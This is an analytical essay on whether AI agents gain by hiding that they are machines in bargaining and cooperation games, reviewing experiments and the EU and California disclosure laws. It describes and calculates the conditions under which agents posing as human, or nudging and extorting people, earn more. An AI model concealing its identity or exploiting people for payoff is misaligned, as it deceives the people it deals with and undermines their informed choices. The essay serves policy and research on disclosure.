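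Cimpeanu and Stewart's honesty condition maximises the agent's payoff, which is not a measure of fairness or of the public's interest. In the ultimatum game, perfectly accurate hidden agents earn slightly more when nudging fails than when it succeeds. In the donation game, agents look for strategies that give people just enough to stay and keep at least half for themselves. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) describe the same problem in recommendation systems and fitness trackers, which benefit from steering users towards outcomes that may not be in the users' interest. Honesty also does not prevent exploitation. The students who knew they were playing a computer could earn at most 1.91 points a round against its extortionate strategy, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

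The benevolent defence would be convincing if hidden agents made people fairer than open ones do. Cimpeanu and Stewart show that hidden agents can succeed, but they don't compare them with open ones. When attitudes are fixed, either kind of agent can make people fairer than the other does.

Even in a single encounter, disclosure can benefit the person but not the agent. In the earlier case, people offer known machines 0.36 instead of 0.40 and demand 0.40 from everyone, with θ = 10 and ε = 0.1. The agent gains from disclosure only if its accuracy is below about 0.05. The person gains whenever the agent's accuracy is below about 0.74, because a better-informed agent makes fewer offers that the person refuses. At an accuracy of 0.5, disclosure would give the person about 0.010 more and the agent 0.027 less, so an agent that maximises its own payoff would not disclose.

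## What experiments and laws on disclosure add

Whether an artificial agent gains from honesty depends on how people change their offers and acceptance thresholds when they know that it is artificial. Cimpeanu and Stewart tried a range of values for these changes, which experiments can measure.

### How people bargain with a known machine

The closest measurement comes from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,905 people played five two-player games online, and another 647 tried to tell the AI's decisions from human ones. In each game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the money. Some participants made one choice in case their partner decided and another in case ChatGPT did. Others made a single choice without knowing whether their partner had handed the decision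 to ChatGPT. Participants saw no results between games.

| Decision | Partner known to be human | Partner's decision known to be ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: share who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
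| Stag hunt: share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: share making the most common choice | 69% | 60% |

In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, but it earns less than not cooperating if the partner does not. People treated ChatGPT worse in all five games. In the ultimatum game, offers fell by a small but clear amount, and thresholds rose by only a twentieth of a unit.

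A difference in social norms may explain the higher thresholds. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) paid people to guess which judgements of a bargaining decision were most common. Across two experiments with 2,658 people, participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. But they thought it no less appropriate for a machine to reject a human's offer than for a human to do so. This is encouraging for nudging, because the agents in the model make low offers unprofitable by refusing them.

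Participants delegated 41% of decisions when they could do so secretly, and they expected others to delegate. Yet when they did not know who was deciding, they behaved as they did with humans. This supports Cimpeanu and Stewart's assumption that people treat every undeclared partner as human, at least for people who get no feedback.

### The honesty condition with measured attitudes

In the model's terms, Dvorak and colleagues found that humans playing with other humans had an average offer of p = 0.481 and an average threshold of q = 0.412. The attitude shifts were c_p ≈ −0.06 and c_q ≈ +0.01. The calculations below apply the model's equations to the unrounded averages, with the same settings as earlier (θ = 10, p_c = 0.25 and ε = 0.1). Neither paper reports the results of these calculations.

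Disclosure cuts what the agent earns from people's offers from 0.438 to 0.400, a loss of about 0.037. The higher threshold reduces its earnings by up to another 0.005. Better accuracy adds at most 0.058, and the gain is that large only for an agent that always underestimated thresholds before. Honesty therefore increases the agent's total earnings only if accuracy (α) is below about one third. If disclosure doesn't improve accuracy (ε = 0), honesty never increases them.

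An accurate agent would need a much larger accuracy gain. At α = 0.8, disclosure would have to remove more than 35% of the agent's errors for honesty to be profitable, and at α = 0.9 more than 71%. Above about 0.93, honesty would be unprofitable even if disclosure removed every error. The one-third cut-off depends more on the assumed values than the general pattern does. It rises to 0.41 if people offer and demand 0.40, as in the paper's example, and to 0.48 if θ is 100 and Dvorak's averages are kept. Neither change would make honesty profitable for an agent that judges people well.

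As in the earlier example, the person's interests are opposed to the agent's. With the measured attitudes and the original settings, people gain from disclosure at every level of accuracy, because they give away a little less and more often receive offers they can accept. At α = 0.8, a person gains about 0.024 and the agent loses about 0.030.

These numbers come from a narrow experiment that used one early version of ChatGPT and one-shot games. The same people chose for humans and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The accuracy gain of 0.1 is still an assumption, since Dvorak and colleagues did not measure whether people reveal their thresholds more readily to a known machine. ChatGPT's earnings also went to a real person, and people might be less generous to a machine that keeps its winnings or passes them to a company.

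Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) later tested the role of a human beneficiary directly in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. They had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could strike a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but humans made every decision, so any difference came from the label. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. The gap was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as autonomous and £0.148 when they described it as acting for a human. The data are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of the description, but they give little sign that players treat an AI better when it acts for a human.

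The discount in opening offers was also much larger than in Dvorak's experiment. Human-labelled players with one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.33 points and the AI 2.39, or 28% less. In the paper's example, a cut of 10.5% was enough to make honesty unprofitable at every level of accuracy. The comparison is loose, because a proposer with two opponents can favour one at the other's expense, which is impossible in an ultimatum game. The gap between offers to humans and offers to AIs fell from about 0.80 points to 0.49 when both opponents had the same label. Disclosure may therefore reduce an agent's payoff more where people can turn to a human instead.

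### Whether the cost fades

One-shot games cannot show what happens once people get used to machines. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment on this question, with discouraging results. The researchers recruited 698 people to play a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds, half with a human and half with a learning algorithm. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

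| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they had been told about their partner. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Bots did best when people thought they were human, and they lost their whole advantage over real people when they disclosed that they were bots. The label made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, and people did not overcome this bias over 50 rounds. Another 190 participants learned beforehand that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but they cooperated no more than those who had not been told this.

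Godazgar and colleagues likewise found no clear narrowing of the gap over ten rounds. But their "AI" players were people, so participants had no distinctive machine behaviour to learn about.

Machines that behave visibly better than people can overcome the initial bias. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or entrust them to one of two candidates. The experimenters tripled the entrusted points, and the chosen candidate decided how much of the 30 points to return. Half the candidates in the mixed groups were bots running GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4.

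When labels revealed the bots, selectors initially chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53%. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. Without labels, selectors in the first experiment chose bots and humans about equally often. These selectors overestimated what humans would return by 1.4 points and underestimated what bots would return by 5.4, because they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans. In an 18-round version, selectors who saw no labels increasingly kept their money, while those who saw labels increasingly chose bots.

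Labels helped people learn about the agents, a benefit of disclosure that the honesty condition leaves out. The model's accuracy gain concerns only what an agent learns about people. But labels may not help the agents in Cimpeanu and Stewart's model much in this way. These agents give each person only the least that person will accept, so people would have no reason to find them more generous than humans.

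Other recent experiments also suggest that behaviour matters more than the label, although they used different games:

- Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found equal trust in humans and AI at the start of a repeated trust game. People later invested more with the AI and were more willing to continue after a loss.
- Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, gave 1,152 people a new partner in each of ten rounds and let the partners talk first. Disclosed agents with instructions to balance their own interests against the common good drew as much cooperation as humans did. Selfish agents drew less, and so did agents that always cooperated, perhaps because some people exploited them.
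- In *Playing Against the Machine*, with 234 participants, one conversation before play raised cooperation with a known GPT-5.2 partner from 49% to 84%. When people could talk before every round, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. Even without any chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.
- *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and partner labels did not, in a setting where people saw only anonymous group totals.

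The negative effect of disclosure can fade, and even reverse, when people can talk to a machine or see that it treats them well. But Godazgar and colleagues, who ran the only bargaining experiment among these, found that the effect persisted. None of these experiments combines a repeated ultimatum game with agents that match people's thresholds.

In Jiang's experiments, generous bots did not make people more generous, whether or not the bots were labelled. Human candidates in groups with hidden bots returned about as much as those in all-human groups. When the bots were labelled, human candidates in the ten-round game returned less as selectors chose them less often. These results are weak evidence against nudging, because the bots did not reward fairness in others. In the model by Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, unconditionally generous agents failed for the same reason.

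### Two disclosure laws

Some lawmakers have already decided that agents should not choose for themselves whether to disclose. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is a set of rules graded by risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Article 50 of the Act covers transparency and binds both providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). The duty in paragraph 1, which concerns machines that talk to people, falls on providers.

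Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The information must be clear and must be given no later than the first interaction. Providers need not disclose this when it is obvious from the context to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty also does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences.

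The EU began enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026) explains in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that a delay to other parts of the Act has put penalties for high-risk AI on hold, but Article 50, which contains the transparency rules, is in effect.

California's bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, is older and narrower. The legislature passed it in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. As enacted, it applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California, but only if the bot is used to encourage a sale or influence a vote, and the user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. Users avoid liability if they disclose the bot clearly and conspicuously.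 The law doesn't specify when they must disclose it, and it places no duty on the platforms that host bots.

An agent that posed as a human to make strangers fairer would normally violate the European rule, Article 50, which has no exception for good intentions. The Act's separate ban on manipulation and deception covers only harmful cases, so it might not apply to a well-meant nudge. In California the same agent would probably be legal if it wasn't trying to sell anything or win votes. The California law might not cover even a sales bot that hid its identity, if it made only truthful offers.

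On this evidence, the European exception for obvious machines should be narrow. The raters in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment could not reliably identify ChatGPT's decisions, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated. They did better in four of the five games when they could read its written reasons. Recognising a machine during a conversation may be harder. Jiang and colleagues' bots wrote messages of about 120 characters, compared with 48 for humans, but selectors in the first experiment still did not learn to favour the bots.

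### What the model implies for a mandate

Cimpeanu and Stewart's honesty condition shows why voluntary disclosure is unreliable, though they do not propose a disclosure rule. An agent may gain from honesty while it is inaccurate, then lose that incentive as it improves. With Dvorak's averages, this happens at an accuracy of about one third, so a company that started with an honest agent could have a reason to conceal a better one. A change in public attitudes could have the same effect without any change to the agent.

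A legal duty to disclose also has to make people aware of the disclosure, because a notice that few people read leaves honesty (β) close to zero. An agent that loses from disclosure would do best with the least visible notice the law allows. Requirements that a notice be clear or conspicuous therefore matter as much as the duty to give one.

A mandate could also weaken nudges that make people fairer. The paper does not calculate this, but the extended equation from the previous section gives a rough estimate if people keep a fixed discount for machines. At the settings used there, with Dvorak's 6% discount, offers have to start at about 0.25 instead of 0.23, and then rise to 0.28 instead of 0.27.

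Nudging would work even less well if people learned an entirely separate strategy for machines. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* gives some reason to doubt that they would, since experience with bots affected how people later treated one another. It does not show that fair offers in particular would carry over. Hiding the agents is also risky, because in the model it can lead people to refuse one another's offers.

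### Whether people have a right to know

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can defend it without showing that it improves cooperation. People may want to know whom they are dealing with because it affects what they reveal, whom they trust and whether they bargain. Concealment makes them decide these things without that knowledge, even when they end up richer. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that the people who interact with machines must decide whether to allow concealment, because any other arrangement would violate their autonomy and dignity.

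They also point out that people can't give this consent case by case, because a machine that asks for permission to pass as human has already revealed itself. People would have to agree in advance on a policy for certain situations. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to prevent prejudice. But a jury knows that the screen is there, while someone talking to a hidden bot may not know that anything is being withheld. The screen also protects musicians from discrimination, and the researchers themselves say that people have no duty to be fair to machines.

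The comparison is stronger when a machine represents someone. A tenant who lets an AI negotiate the rent might pay more because the landlord dislikes machines, and such losses could be large, judging by the 18% gap in group bargaining. Disclosure would then protect the landlord's right to know at the tenant's expense.

This is the best argument for measuring the losses from disclosure, even for those who think disclosure is worth them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* release on the 2019 study reports the researchers' view that society will have to decide where transparency is essential and where efficiency matters more. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency needs support from measures that build trust, such as independent testing of AI systems. Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that the long-term benefits may outweigh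 the early losses.

A possible compromise is to tell people that some partners may be machines without saying which. This respects their autonomy more than complete secrecy does, and it did not reduce cooperation in Dvorak's one-shot games. It worked less well in Jiang's 18-round experiment, where people who had received such a warning but saw no labels became less willing over time to invest in anyone. It would probably not satisfy Article 50(1), because people would not be told when a particular partner is a machine.
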